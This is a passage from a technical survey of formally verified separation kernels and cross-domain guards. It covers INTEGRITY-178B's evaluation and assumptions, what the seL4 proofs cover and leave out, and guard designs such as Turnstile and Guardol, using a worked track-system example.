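The Common Criteria classify evidence by rigour as formal, semiformal or informal. Formal evidence is mathematics with machine-checked proofs, and informal evidence is an argument in ordinary language. For INTEGRITY-178B, semiformal evidence was mathematical, but only some of the proofs were machine-checked.

For INTEGRITY-178B, the security policy (GWVr2), the functional specification of the kernel's interfaces, and the proof connecting the two were formal. The high-level and low-level designs were semiformal, as were the arguments connecting them to each other and to the functional specification. People then compared the low-level design with the C code. The machine-checked part of the evidence is therefore weaker than for the AAMP7G, where ACL2 checked the whole argument down to the model that reviewers compared with the microcode.

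The formal and semiformal analysis also left out the kernel's hardware-dependent layer, the C and assembly code that deals directly with a particular processor and circuit board. This let Green Hills reuse the same analysis across the many processors and boards that INTEGRITY-178B runs on. The ACL2 model includes the layer only as a list of functions and the properties of those functions that the rest of the proof relies on.

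Reviewers had to confirm by hand that the real code has those properties. They documented how each function met a list of good coding characteristics, such as the absence of pointer arithmetic. The list came from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs Common Criteria evaluations in the United States. The layer is small, but it presumably contains the code that sets up the processor's memory protection. A mistake there could let one partition read another's memory even if every ACL2 proof was correct.

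The theorem also assumes that start-up leaves the kernel in a secure state. The security target (Green Hills Software, 2008), which sets out what evaluators are to check, required only an informal description of the start-up code and the tool that loads the kernel, although the developers also had to test the start-up code.

### What the 2008 evaluation covered

The evaluation began in April 2005, according to Green Hills Software (2005). SAIC, a contractor with a commercial testing laboratory, finished its part three years later, and the NSA completed its own tests in August 2008. The certificate followed on 1 September.

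NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) defines the evaluated product as one version of the kernel, with no device drivers, on one model of circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. Customers can put drivers in the partitions, where a faulty driver has no special privileges. This would suit the network drivers that HIGH and LOW need. Green Hills could later add restricted drivers that run partly in privileged mode, under a procedure for maintaining the rating, but the evaluators did not examine any.

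Green Hills' tests were entirely automatic and aimed to exercise every instruction and branch in the code. The company measured this coverage on the compiled program, so the tests also gave some evidence about the compiler's output, which the ACL2 proofs do not cover. Running every branch is still far from trying every input or order of events. The SAIC team reran the whole suite and added a few tests, mostly of the configuration tools.

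The NSA's specialists then tried to break into the system, using tools they had developed and those available to SAIC. They concluded that it could resist an attacker with "high attack potential", the most capable kind in the Common Criteria. This evidence is valuable because it covers the actual card and software, including the parts outside the ACL2 model, but it is limited to the attacks that one team thought to try.

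Green Hills advertised the result as "EAL6+", and its press release (Green Hills Software, 2008) called the product "secure by anyone's definition" and promised systems "that cannot be hacked". NIAP, however, stated that the product does not technically satisfy any Evaluation Assurance Level. It satisfied the SKPP's "High Robustness" requirements, which combine 17 standard assurance requirements with 19 that the SKPP defines, and this combination matches none of the seven levels.

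Besides the vendor, Richards also uses the label, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version reads "EAL 6+, High Robustness". The label works as a rough comparison, since some of the requirements go beyond EAL6, but a buyer has to read the SKPP's own list to learn what the evaluators examined.

### Risks left to the integrator

Every Common Criteria evaluation depends on assumptions about how customers will use the product. Some of the assumptions for INTEGRITY-178B are routine: security guards and locks protect the hardware, and the people who configure the product are competent and trustworthy. Two others are directly relevant to a cross-domain system.

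The assumption A.TRUSTED_FLOWS concerns any program with unrestricted access to data in several security classes. Customers must have as much confidence in such a program as the data require. In the track system, that program is the guard. The kernel keeps other partitions from bypassing the guard, but the certificate provides no evidence that the guard removes the sensor's name.

A.COVERT_CHANNELS is a more awkward assumption. If the kernel has covert channels, customers must trust every program on the computer enough to accept the risk that it will use them. But MILS was designed to let HIGH run an ordinary, untrusted operating system. To the extent that covert channels remain, the assumption puts HIGH's software back into the trusted computing base.

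Some covert channels between partitions remain. Green Hills Software searched for them and estimated how much information each could carry in the worst case. The security target also describes an effect called jitter. If a program calls the kernel just before its turn ends, the next partition starts late, by an amount that depends on the call. HIGH could choose its calls to send a message, and the next partition could read it by checking a clock. GWVr2 does not model time, so this would not contradict the proof.

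According to NIAP, the kernel can eliminate most covert channels and reduce the rest to any chosen rate, but this lowers performance. The integrator, the organisation that builds the complete system, decides how to balance the two. A channel of one bit per second would leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. An integrator needs figures from Green Hills's covert-channel report to calculate the rate for a given configuration, but the report did not come with the product. Green Hills offered help with the calculation under a separate contract.

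### The 2011 re-evaluation

A second certificate, dated 31 January 2011, covers a newer version of the kernel on the same model of card. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) repeats the 2008 assumptions and again finds that the product satisfies no EAL. The SAIC team reran the developer's tests, and the NSA repeated its penetration testing. Two of the differences from 2008 matter for security.

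The card plugs into a PCI bus, which connects it to other devices. In 2008, NIAP stated that the kernel took power from the bus but did not depend on the bus or its attached devices for security. In 2011, NIAP warned that customers may have to trust some of those devices because of the way PCI hardware works, and may also have to trust a partition that controls certain device registers. NIAP doesn't explain further, but the likely reason is direct memory access, which lets a device reach memory regardless of the partitions and which Rushby's British kernel had banned.

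The card was the same model, so the dependency probably existed in 2008 too. If so, evaluators had approved an overly optimistic description of the hardware after a three-year evaluation that included formal proofs and NSA penetration testing. The ACL2 proofs could not have revealed the dependency because the formal model did not include the bus.

The other difference is a warning about the processor's second-level cache. The evaluated configuration keeps this cache turned off, partly to stop programs from using it as a covert channel, and the evaluators did not consider what happens when it is on. NIAP expected customers to want it on for speed and cautioned that this could seriously affect security.

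The evidence for the two products compares as follows:

| | AAMP7G | INTEGRITY-178B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with a machine checking the proof | GWV for a model of all the trusted microcode | GWVr2 for the functional specification; part of the argument about the more detailed designs |
| Reviewed by people | Match between the model and the microcode, line by line | Match between the low-level design and the C code; the hardware-dependent layer; start-up and loading; covert channels |
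| Tested | Instruction set, in acceptance tests | Every instruction and branch of the kernel; resistance to NSA penetration testing |
| Assumed | Correct circuits; well-formed control blocks that permit only the intended flows | Correct processor and card; a correct configuration; physical protection; trustworthy guards; programs trusted not to use the remaining covert channels; from 2011, trust in some PCI devices where present |

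## What is proved about seL4

The certificates for the AAMP7G and INTEGRITY-178B depend partly on people's judgement that an ACL2 model matches the real code. seL4, an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney, avoids that comparison because its central proof is about the C source code itself. The researchers finished this proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Later proofs extend it to the machine code that the processor runs and to security properties such as confidentiality.

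### Capabilities and memory

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that it contains only the functions that have to run in the processor's privileged mode. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

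A program on seL4 can use a resource only through a capability, an unforgeable token that names the resource and the holder's rights to it. The resource might be a page of memory or a channel to another program. The kernel stores all the capabilities itself, and programs refer to them by number, so a program cannot make one up. In the track system, each partition would hold capabilities for its own private memory plus these:

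| Partition | `inbox` memory | `outbox` memory | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | read and write | none | may signal GUARD |
| GUARD | read | read and write | may wait for HIGH's signal; may signal LOW |
| LOW | none | read | may wait for GUARD's signal |

HIGH writes a track to `inbox` and signals GUARD that it is there. seL4 can also pass messages directly between programs, but the sender then waits until the receiver is ready, and that wait could carry information back to the sender. Shared memory and signals therefore suit one-way flows better.

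seL4 makes user programs supply the memory for the kernel's records, such as the record of each running thread. At start-up, the kernel gives the first user program capabilities to all the free memory, which the project calls "untyped". To create a thread, a program must "retype" some of its untyped memory into a thread record, which only the kernel can then read or write. A program in HIGH that creates threads without limit therefore exhausts only HIGH's memory. Most kernels instead keep a common pool of memory for their records. If HIGH could make the kernel use up that pool, LOW's requests would start to fail, which would both disrupt LOW and send it a message.

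### Functional correctness of the C code

The chain of proofs starts from an abstract specification, written in Isabelle/HOL, which describes what every kernel call does but leaves out most of the details of how. For example, the original specification let the scheduler pick any thread that was ready to run. A more detailed design specification fixes the order in which the kernel searches its thread queues. The C code adds the pointers that link the queues together.

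A refinement proof connects these levels. The researchers first define when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification. For instance, a linked list in C must contain the same threads in the same order as a list in the specification. Then they show, for each kernel call and interrupt, that if the C program and the specification start in corresponding states, whatever the C code does matches something the specification permits, and the two end in corresponding states. By induction, the same is true of a run of any length.

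The resulting theorem is functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The specification contains no buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or crashes, so the theorem rules them out in the verified code. A further proof covers the "fast path", a hand-optimised routine for the most common messages between programs.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team developed the kernel and the proof together. Programmers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle/HOL. They could run user programs on the prototype in a simulator and correct the design early. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell needs a support library much larger than seL4 and pauses unpredictably to reclaim memory.

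A mistake in this rewriting would make the refinement proof fail, so reviewers do not have to compare the two versions by hand, as they did for INTEGRITY-178B. The finished proof does not use the Haskell prototype.

A prover can also detect code that the verification has missed, which ACL2 could not do for the AAMP7G's microcode. A thread on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, describes the procedure. Engineers list the kernel's entry points once by hand. Isabelle reads the C source, and every function that an entry point calls, directly or indirectly, must have either a proof or an explicit assumption. Otherwise the top-level proof fails. People must still judge whether the specification describes a useful kernel and whether the assumptions are true, but they need not check thousands of lines of code against a model.

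Isabelle reads the kernel source after preprocessing, when the build system has already chosen the code for one processor and one set of options. Some of the code differs in a kernel built for another processor. The project therefore proves each configuration separately, and a product that uses seL4 with other options may have no proof.

### From C to machine code

The C proof alone does not show that the compiler produced the right machine code, which is what the processor runs. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and could contain bugs. Even without a bug, GCC might give ambiguous C code a different meaning from the one the proof assumes.

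Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group that created seL4, dealt with this by checking the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler. The group's *Proving compilation correctness* outlines the method, called translation validation. A tool interprets the C code exactly as the functional correctness proof does, and interprets the compiled program using a formal model of the processor's instructions. It translates both into a common form and breaks them into matching pieces. Automatic solvers then try to prove that each pair of pieces gives the same results from the same inputs.

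If they succeed, the compiled kernel also does only what the abstract specification allows, and neither the compiler nor the linker is in the trusted computing base. For INTEGRITY-178B, the evidence about the compiler's output came from tests.

This link is slightly weaker than the others. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that two of the solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, do not give the same level of assurance as Isabelle/HOL. Klein and colleagues add that the result is strictly speaking not a single theorem inside Isabelle, although it fits logically with the theorems proved there. The method also restricts how engineers can compile the kernel. Trustworthy Systems reports success at moderate optimisation levels but not at more aggressive ones.

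Thomas Sewell and colleagues completed seL4's original binary verification tool in 2013. Nick Spinale of the Colias Group, a software company, has since resumed its development with funding from the seL4 Foundation. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) describes the tool's history and design, and in 2026 Spinale reported work to strengthen and generalize it.

### Integrity and availability

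A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets HIGH overwrite GUARD's memory. The next theorems are therefore about what the specification permits.

The integrity theorem is that a program on seL4 cannot modify data without authority. To state it, the researchers label every object with its owner and use the distribution of capabilities to derive a map of who may write to what. When HIGH runs, or the kernel acts on HIGH's behalf, only what the map allows HIGH to modify can change. In the track system, that includes `inbox` but neither `outbox` nor GUARD's private memory. A companion theorem, authority confinement, is that programs cannot pass capabilities in a way that gives HIGH more authority than the map allows.

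Because of refinement, integrity also holds for the C code without a separate proof. If no behaviour in the specification changes `outbox` while HIGH runs, and the C code has no behaviours outside the specification, the C code cannot change `outbox` either. Klein and colleagues found these proofs much easier than proving functional correctness because they could work with the simpler specification.

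Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources. For memory, this follows largely from seL4's requirement that each program supply the memory for the kernel objects it creates. But under priority scheduling, a high-priority program that never stops can keep the others from running, so the designer has to limit its processor time with a timetable or a time budget.

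A limit of this kind is only reliable if the kernel's calls finish promptly. Researchers have calculated an upper bound on how long each call can take, using an automatic analysis of the compiled kernel that was done outside Isabelle. The first analysis was for Armv6 processors, and it went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser reports that Trustworthy Systems has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

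### Confidentiality

Under the confidentiality theorem, a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. The theorem is a form of intransitive noninterference, so it allows information to flow from HIGH to LOW through GUARD but not directly. With this theorem, seL4 can serve as a separation kernel.

Unlike integrity, confidentiality can be lost in refinement. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread. A C scheduler could then run LOW's first thread when a secret bit in HIGH is 1, and LOW's second thread when the bit is 0. This satisfies the specification, but LOW can read the bit from the order in which its threads run. Refinement can lose confidentiality because it is defined over pairs of runs with different secrets, rather than by excluding individual bad behaviours as integrity is, and a choice left open in the specification can hide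 a difference between the two runs. The proof by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues therefore needed a version of the specification that leaves no such choices open.

The theorem also applies only between domains. A domain in seL4 is a group of threads, and domains take turns running on a fixed timetable. HIGH, GUARD and LOW would each be one domain. As in the GWV theorem, the fixed timetable prevents the order of turns from depending on HIGH's secrets.

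Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since implemented and verified a version that lets a running system switch between several fixed timetables. HIGH and LOW could have long turns while their operating systems start up, then shorter ones so that each responds quickly to its network.

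The proof assumes that its hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, an assumption the seL4 Foundation says is false. The theorem covers information the kernel stores but not how long operations take, so HIGH could still signal to LOW through the processor's cache.

All three security properties depend on capabilities being distributed correctly at the start. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a language, capDL, in which a designer can specify the intended distribution, much like the table above. When the system starts, an initialiser program reads this description and creates the objects and capabilities. On some processors, a proof shows that the resulting system conforms to the description, so someone still has to check the description but not the initialiser's code.

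### Coverage by processor

No processor has every proof. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent announcements to show the status of the proofs in late 2026. MCS, in the last row, is a configuration for real-time systems.

| | 32-bit Arm | AArch64 (64-bit Arm) | 64-bit RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness of the C code | proved | proved | proved | proved |
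| Fast path | proved | proved | in progress | not covered |
| Binary correctness | proved | not proved | proved in 2021, but missing from the current list | not proved |
| Integrity | proved | proved | proved | not proved |
| Confidentiality | proved | proved in August 2026 | proved | not proved |
| System initialisation | proved | started | not proved | not proved |
| Security proofs that cover virtual machines | no | yes | no | no |
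| Functional correctness with MCS | design only | in progress | proved in June 2026 | none listed |

Heiser (2022) dates the binary correctness proof for RISC-V to May 2021, and both Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* report it. However, *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness only for 32-bit Arm, so it is unclear whether anyone has rerun the RISC-V proof on recent releases.

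The columns also omit differences between configurations. The 32-bit Arm kernel with the complete set of proofs supports neither floating-point arithmetic nor virtual machines. Other 32-bit Arm configurations support one or the other, but only their functional correctness is proved. On x86, the proved configuration excludes virtual machines and has no security theorems, so an engineer who builds a cross-domain system on an ordinary PC or server cannot claim proved separation.

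The track system's design lets HIGH and LOW run ordinary operating systems, and unmodified Linux usually runs on seL4 in a virtual machine. AArch64 is the only architecture on which the integrity and confidentiality proofs cover a kernel that supports virtual machines, but its proofs stop at the C code. A designer therefore has to choose between proofs that cover virtual machines and proofs that reach the machine code.

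### Virtual CPUs and floating-point registers

Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that extending the 32-bit security proofs to AArch64 meant covering two new kinds of object. One is the virtual CPU, which holds the processor state of an operating system in a virtual machine. The other holds a thread's floating-point values.

Both are awkward because their contents are not always in memory. Suppose HIGH leaves a vehicle's exact position in a floating-point register when its turn ends. If GUARD does no floating-point arithmetic, the kernel can save time by leaving the register alone. The position then stays in the processor while GUARD runs, and the kernel must save it to memory and replace it before LOW can read the register. A confidentiality proof therefore has to track whose data each register contains, even when the owner is not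 running. Barry reports that this required new proof techniques.

The low-level code that moves these values in and out of the registers is still assumed to be correct. For this reason, verified configurations were affected by a fault that let one thread in a virtual machine overwrite another thread's value in a register called PAR_EL1. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed the fault one month before Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof.

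### Several cores and real-time systems

All the proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core. The existing proof assumes that each kernel call finishes before the next begins, but on a multicore machine, several cores can run kernel code at once and change the same data. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, added this limit as a footnote to the project's slogan, "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel".

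seL4 already has an unverified multicore version in which all cores share one kernel and a lock admits one core at a time. The project is verifying a different design, the multikernel, which runs an independent copy of seL4 with its own memory on each core. Each copy is then close to the single-core program that the existing proof describes, although the researchers must still prove that the copies stay out of one another's memory.

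The multikernel may also be faster. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit that the shared kernel's lock can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel verification to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

The MCS (mixed-criticality systems) configuration lets a designer give each program a budget of processor time, for example 2 microseconds in every 10 for a network driver, so that an urgent program still meets its deadlines. Adding these budgets required wide-ranging changes to the kernel. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof of the MCS configuration for RISC-V in June 2026 and is now porting it to AArch64. The new proof does not cover integrity or confidentiality, so a designer who wants proved confidentiality cannot yet use MCS budgets.

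### What the proofs leave out

The current proof does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code, because it begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state. The researchers proved an earlier version of this code against a precise specification but have not updated that proof. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company building a hosting platform on seL4, has proposed moving most of the start-up decisions into a separate program that would hand the kernel a list of resources. This would make it easier to specify the state in which the kernel has to start.

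The kernel also contains about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, and a similar amount for other processors. This code switches between user programs and the kernel and manages hardware such as the caches. It is carefully reviewed by hand rather than proved correct, and review can miss errors. For example, the July 2026 release also fixed a system crash in cache operations that the proofs for verified 32-bit Arm kernels assume are correct.

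The proof fully covers how seL4 uses the processor's memory protection to separate user programs. The same hardware also translates the kernel's own memory accesses, and the proof assumes that these behave normally if certain conditions hold. Isabelle checks that the kernel meets those conditions, but it cannot check that the researchers identified every condition needed.

The theorems apply only if the hardware works as the formal model describes. They do not cover a chip with a design fault or an attacker who changes memory by overheating or irradiating it.

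The proofs assume that no device uses direct memory access, which bypasses the processor's memory protection, to write to GUARD's memory or the kernel's. This is probably the most troublesome assumption for a cross-domain system. HIGH's network card copies packets to addresses that its driver supplies. If HIGH's operating system controls that driver, an attacker who takes over HIGH could make the card write to either memory.

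Many chips have a second protection unit, an IOMMU, that restricts the addresses each device can reach. seL4 supports these units on some platforms, but no verified configuration covers them. A designer can verify the driver, put a small verified program between HIGH and the card, or use the IOMMU and trust unverified kernel code to set it up. NIAP's 2011 warning about PCI devices left users of INTEGRITY-178B with a similar problem.

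User programs are outside the kernel's proofs by design, so GUARD needs a proof of its own.

### The gap between the kernel and user programs

Proving that GUARD works correctly requires knowing exactly what seL4's system calls do. Programmers normally learn this from the reference manual, which describes the calls in English. The C code matches seL4's abstract specification, but Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes.

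Proofs about programs often use Hoare triples, each of which states that if one condition is true before a piece of code runs, and the code finishes, a second condition is true afterwards. Researchers at UNSW Sydney used such triples to verify the main message loop of the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4. Their proof needed a triple for each system call in the loop. They had to assume these triples because no one had derived them from seL4's specification.

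Deriving these triples is difficult. For example, GUARD could use the call `Recv` to wait for HIGH's signal. Roughly, the triple would be that if GUARD is allowed to wait for the signal and calls `Recv`, then when the call returns, GUARD has the signal and nothing else it relies on has changed. Even for the simple case where a signal is already waiting and the kernel returns at once, Sison's group had to prove new, more specific facts about the kernel, including that it leaves the rest of GUARD's visible state unchanged.

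If GUARD calls `Recv` when no signal is waiting, the kernel suspends GUARD and runs other programs. HIGH might make hundreds of unrelated system calls, and the timer might interrupt it many times, before HIGH calls `Signal` and the kernel wakes GUARD. GUARD's programmer sees a single call, but the kernel handles one event that suspends GUARD, any number of irrelevant events, and another that wakes it. The existing proof describes each event separately. To obtain a single triple for `Recv`, the researchers must show that no sequence of irrelevant events disturbs GUARD while it waits, and then combine the descriptions of the separate events.

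Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for a call that waits on another process. The closest was the verification of CertiKOS, another kernel, which covered a call that waits for input or output. The seL4 proofs are almost complete for a few cases, and the group plans to continue with the other calls the Microkit uses.

The gap does not weaken the integrity and confidentiality theorems, which are about the specification itself, so LOW still cannot read `inbox`. But the integrity theorem restricts only what programs can do to one another. It would not rule out a version of `Recv` that damaged GUARD's own memory, because GUARD has authority to change that memory. Years of tests and use make such a fault unlikely, but until the missing triples exist, a proof that a guard on seL4 filters every track correctly must assume how `Recv` behaves.

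## Proving that a guard checks messages correctly

The kernel theorems would still hold if GUARD copied every track to `outbox` unchanged, including the sensor name. *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, by Hardin, Slind and colleagues, describes a similar problem on a drone. Isolation stops attacks through unintended channels, but a compromised ground station can still send a malformed message through an intended one and crash the flight planner that reads it.

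Proving that a guard is correct requires a specification of what it should do. *Automated Deductive Translation of Guardol Programs and Specifications into SMT-Provable Properties* (Slind, 2013) lists two properties that every guard should have: it finishes processing every message, and no message makes it crash. Other properties depend on the guard's job, for example that no forbidden word gets past a forbidden-word filter. A guard that rejects everything would satisfy all of these, so a complete specification must also state which messages the guard should let through.

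### The Message Flow Modulator

Researchers at the University of Texas completed a guard with such a specification in 1982. Their Message Flow Modulator monitored sensitive messages from a US Navy ocean-surveillance system. *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs* (Good, 1984) describes it as a filter between two computers that searches messages of up to 7,200 characters for phrases matching a list of patterns. If a message contains no such phrase, the filter forwards it with a minor change. Otherwise, it logs the message with a description of the pattern that matched.

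The specification has the form

```
y = f(x, r)   and   z = g(x, r)
```

where x is the incoming stream of characters, r is the list of patterns, y is the output to the receiving computer and z is the log. The functions f and g fix every output character for every possible input, including badly formatted input. Good's group also verified a network interface with a weaker specification, and Good likens the difference to that between y = f(x) and y < x.

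The researchers wrote the modulator in Gypsy, a Pascal-like language with its own proof tools. From the program and its specification, the tools generated 304 formulas that together imply the program meets the specification. The researchers added 44 lemmas. The tools proved 146 of these 348 statements automatically and checked human-guided proofs of another 198. The researchers initially assumed the remaining four and proved them later. An outside group then tested the modulator in a live setting, and it passed every test on the first attempt.

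Good warned that a proved program can still misbehave if its specification is not what people wanted. This risk is especially high with a list of forbidden phrases. The modulator's patterns allow for punctuation between letters, so an entry for "R7" could also catch "R-7" but would miss "R seven". Later guards mostly list what may pass instead. A Rockwell Collins patent, *Evaluatable high-assurance guard for security applications* (Hardin, Greve and colleagues, 2009), describes a guard that forwards a packet only if it has the format specified in an interface document.

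In *General Message Flow Modulator*, Siebert and Good (1984) extended the design to a family of guards. Their proof leaves the message format and the filters unspecified. It shows that the program applies the appropriate filter to every message and the appropriate transformation to every message that passes. Anyone building a guard of this kind can reuse the proof, but still has to prove that the filter is correct.

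### Turnstile: one trusted engine between Linux computers

Rockwell Collins built its Turnstile guard around the AAMP7G, whose NSA certificate already covered the separation of partitions. Bortz, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Turnstile*, divide the work among three kinds of component:

- Three offload engines, each an ARM computer running Linux, connect to the high, low and audit networks and handle the network protocols.
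- Three guard data movers carry bytes between the offload engines and the guard engine. They do nothing on their own initiative, and only the guard engine can configure them, at start-up.
- One guard engine, containing the AAMP7G, decides which messages pass.

This design is close to the three-partition track system, but HIGH and LOW have their own computers. The AAMP7G's partitions separate jobs inside the guard engine, such as checking messages going down, checking messages going up, and keeping the audit log. Customers can install their own software on the offload engines without changing the guard. According to the patent, only the format-checking code then needs evaluation at a high assurance level.

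When Turnstile blocks a message going from high to low, it sends the high-side offload engine a notice with the message's number, the time and the reason. The notice stays on the high side, so it opens no new path to the low network. Bortz and colleagues give a maximum delay of 40 milliseconds for messages of up to 1 kilobyte, not counting the customer's own software.

### An access rule and its proof

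A Turnstile policy pairs each destination with a rule about the security labels on a message. This rule accepts Top Secret messages that are releasable to Australia:

```
AND
  EQUAL classification TS
  AND
    CONTAINS disseminationControls REL
    CONTAINS releasableTo AUS
```

Each operator comes before its arguments. The first test requires the classification label to be exactly `TS`. The other two require the message's dissemination controls to include `REL` and the countries that may receive it to include `AUS`.

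The engineers defined the meaning of such rules with an ACL2 function called `acl-eval`. In simplified notation, three of its cases are:

```
eval(AND r s, m)       =  eval(r, m) and eval(s, m)
eval(EQUAL f v, m)     =  whether field f of m equals v
eval(CONTAINS f v, m)  =  whether field f of m includes v
```

The rule accepts a Top Secret message marked `REL` and releasable to Australia and Britain because all three tests are true. For a Secret message with the same markings, the first test is false, which makes the whole rule false.

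If the message lacks the field that a test refers to, the test returns a third value, "undefined", instead of true or false. This matters for rules containing NOT. Suppose a rule accepts anything that is *not* Top Secret, and a message arrives without a classification label. If a missing label made the EQUAL test false, NOT would change the result to true and the guard would release the message. The third value presumably exists to prevent this.

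The guard is written in Ada, but the proof is about the compiled program. ACL2 already had a model of the AAMP7G's instruction set, and a tool called vFaat supplied the structure of the compiled code and a description of the data. The engineers used these to prove that the machine code implements `acl-eval`, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base. Because `acl-eval` takes the rule as an input, customers can write new rules without a new proof.

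The theorem assumes that the program's stack is large enough and does not overlap the code, and that the data structures fit in memory. The engineers passed some higher-level conditions back to SPARK, a tool that analyses Ada source code. People also have to judge whether `acl-eval` matches the written description of the rules, and running it on sample messages helps them do so.

A larger limitation is that the rule examines only the labels, not the data they describe. Rockwell Collins demonstrated Turnstile by sending vehicle tracks from an American network to a coalition one, and software on the American side labeled the messages before they reached the guard. If an error or an attacker caused that software to wrongly mark a track as releasable, even a guard proved correct would pass the track, including the sensor name.

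Turnstile later received accreditation at Protection Level 5, the highest level in the US intelligence community's rules at the time, according to *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (Hardin and Slind, 2014). Rockwell Collins also made two variants. MicroTurnstile, which also uses the AAMP7, is about the size of a stick of gum and filters USB traffic in equipment that soldiers carry. SecureOne runs Turnstile's guard software on different hardware with a commercial separation kernel. A proof about AAMP7G machine code does not apply to machine code for another processor, so SecureOne's compiled code would need a new proof.

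### Guardol: a language for writing guards

Turnstile's rules can compare labels, but many guards must also alter messages or examine their contents. Each manufacturer had its own language for this, with little support for verification. In *Guardol*, Gacek, Hardin and colleagues (2011) introduced a common language that looks like Ada and borrows its data types from ML, which is well suited to tree-shaped data such as email and XML. Engineers have since used it to program Turnstile, MicroTurnstile and a competitor's product, the Raytheon High-Speed Guard.

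One of Slind's examples filters radar reports of moving ground vehicles. The guard starts with a result of zero and sets one bit for each failed check:

```
if (pkt.classification != 5)
  then result := result | (1 << 3);
  else skip;
```

Other checks cover the classification system, the security code and the exercise number. A final result of zero means the packet passed every check, and any other value shows which checks it failed.

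Guardol has no pointers, because they make proofs harder, and no infinite loops, because a guard should always finish. It also has no commands for input or output.

To prove a property of a Guardol program, the tools first translate the program into the logic of HOL4. A small example from Gacek and colleagues swaps two variables, `a` and `b`, using a temporary third. HOL4 constructs the function `swapFn(a, b) = (b, a)` from the three assignments. It also proves that if the program finishes, `a` and `b` end with the values that `swapFn` gives for their starting values. Slind calls this result a decompilation theorem.

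Suppose the programmer specifies that swapping twice restores the original values. The decompilation theorem reduces this to `swapFn(swapFn(a, b)) = (a, b)`, a purely mathematical statement. HOL4 passes such statements to RADA, a tool from the University of Minnesota that uses the automatic solvers Z3 and CVC4.

Trees are harder because a message may contain any number of nested parts. HOL4 sets up a proof by induction, in which the solver assumes that a property holds for both branches of a node and must show that it holds for the node. RADA can reason about functions that reduce a tree to one value, such as the sum of its numbers. It expands the function a few levels and treats the values of the remaining branches as unknowns. This works well for sums because any total can come from infinitely many trees, so an unknown value always corresponds to some real branch.

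A proof can fail because the property is false, because HOL4 chose the wrong induction, or because the solver cannot decide the formula. Slind found it difficult to tell the programmer which of these had happened.

Guardol's early proofs covered less than Turnstile's proof about its rules. They applied to the Guardol source but not to the Ada program, which the tools generated separately. An Ada programmer also had to write the input and output code and any external functions. In one of Gacek and colleagues' examples, the guard walks through a tree of messages and calls an external function to search each one for forbidden words, so a proof about that guard has to assume that the search works.

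### Compiling a pattern into a state machine

A Turnstile customer wanted to filter computer log messages with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Hardin and Slind found it impractical to express the customer's pattern in Turnstile's rules, so they added regular expressions to Guardol.

The star in `(ab)*` means "repeated any number of times, including none", so the expression matches the empty string, `ab`, `abab` and so on. Hardin and Slind turned such expressions into fast programs using derivatives, a method Janusz Brzozowski published in 1964. The derivative of an expression with respect to a character describes what may still follow once that character has been read. For example, if an expression matches `cat`, its derivative with respect to `c` matches `at`.

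Two rules are enough for this example. Write D_x(r) for the derivative of r with respect to the character x.

```
D_x(r s) = D_x(r) s      if r does not match the empty string
D_x(r*)  = D_x(r) r*
```

Start with `(ab)*` and call it state 0.

- After `a`, the derivative is `b(ab)*`, since a `b` must come next. This expression is new, so it becomes state 1.
- After `b`, nothing can make the string match, because every non-empty match starts with `a`. The derivative is the expression that matches nothing, written ∅, which becomes state 2.

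From state 1, the character `b` leads back to `(ab)*`, which is state 0. The character `a` leads to ∅, and from ∅ every character leads back to ∅. There are no new expressions, so the construction is complete. A state accepts if its expression matches the empty string, which is true only of state 0.

| State | Remaining expression | Next state after `a` | Next state after `b` | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
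| 0 | `(ab)*` | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | `b(ab)*` | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2 | ∅ | 2 | 2 | no |

On the input `abab`, the machine goes through states 1, 0, 1 and 0 and accepts. On `aba` it ends in state 1 and rejects. The compiler must simplify expressions as it goes. If it did not reduce "the empty string followed by `(ab)*`" to `(ab)*`, it would add an unnecessary state, and for some patterns it might never stop.

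The resulting program is a loop that looks up one table entry for each character. A more complicated pattern makes the table bigger but adds no steps to the loop.

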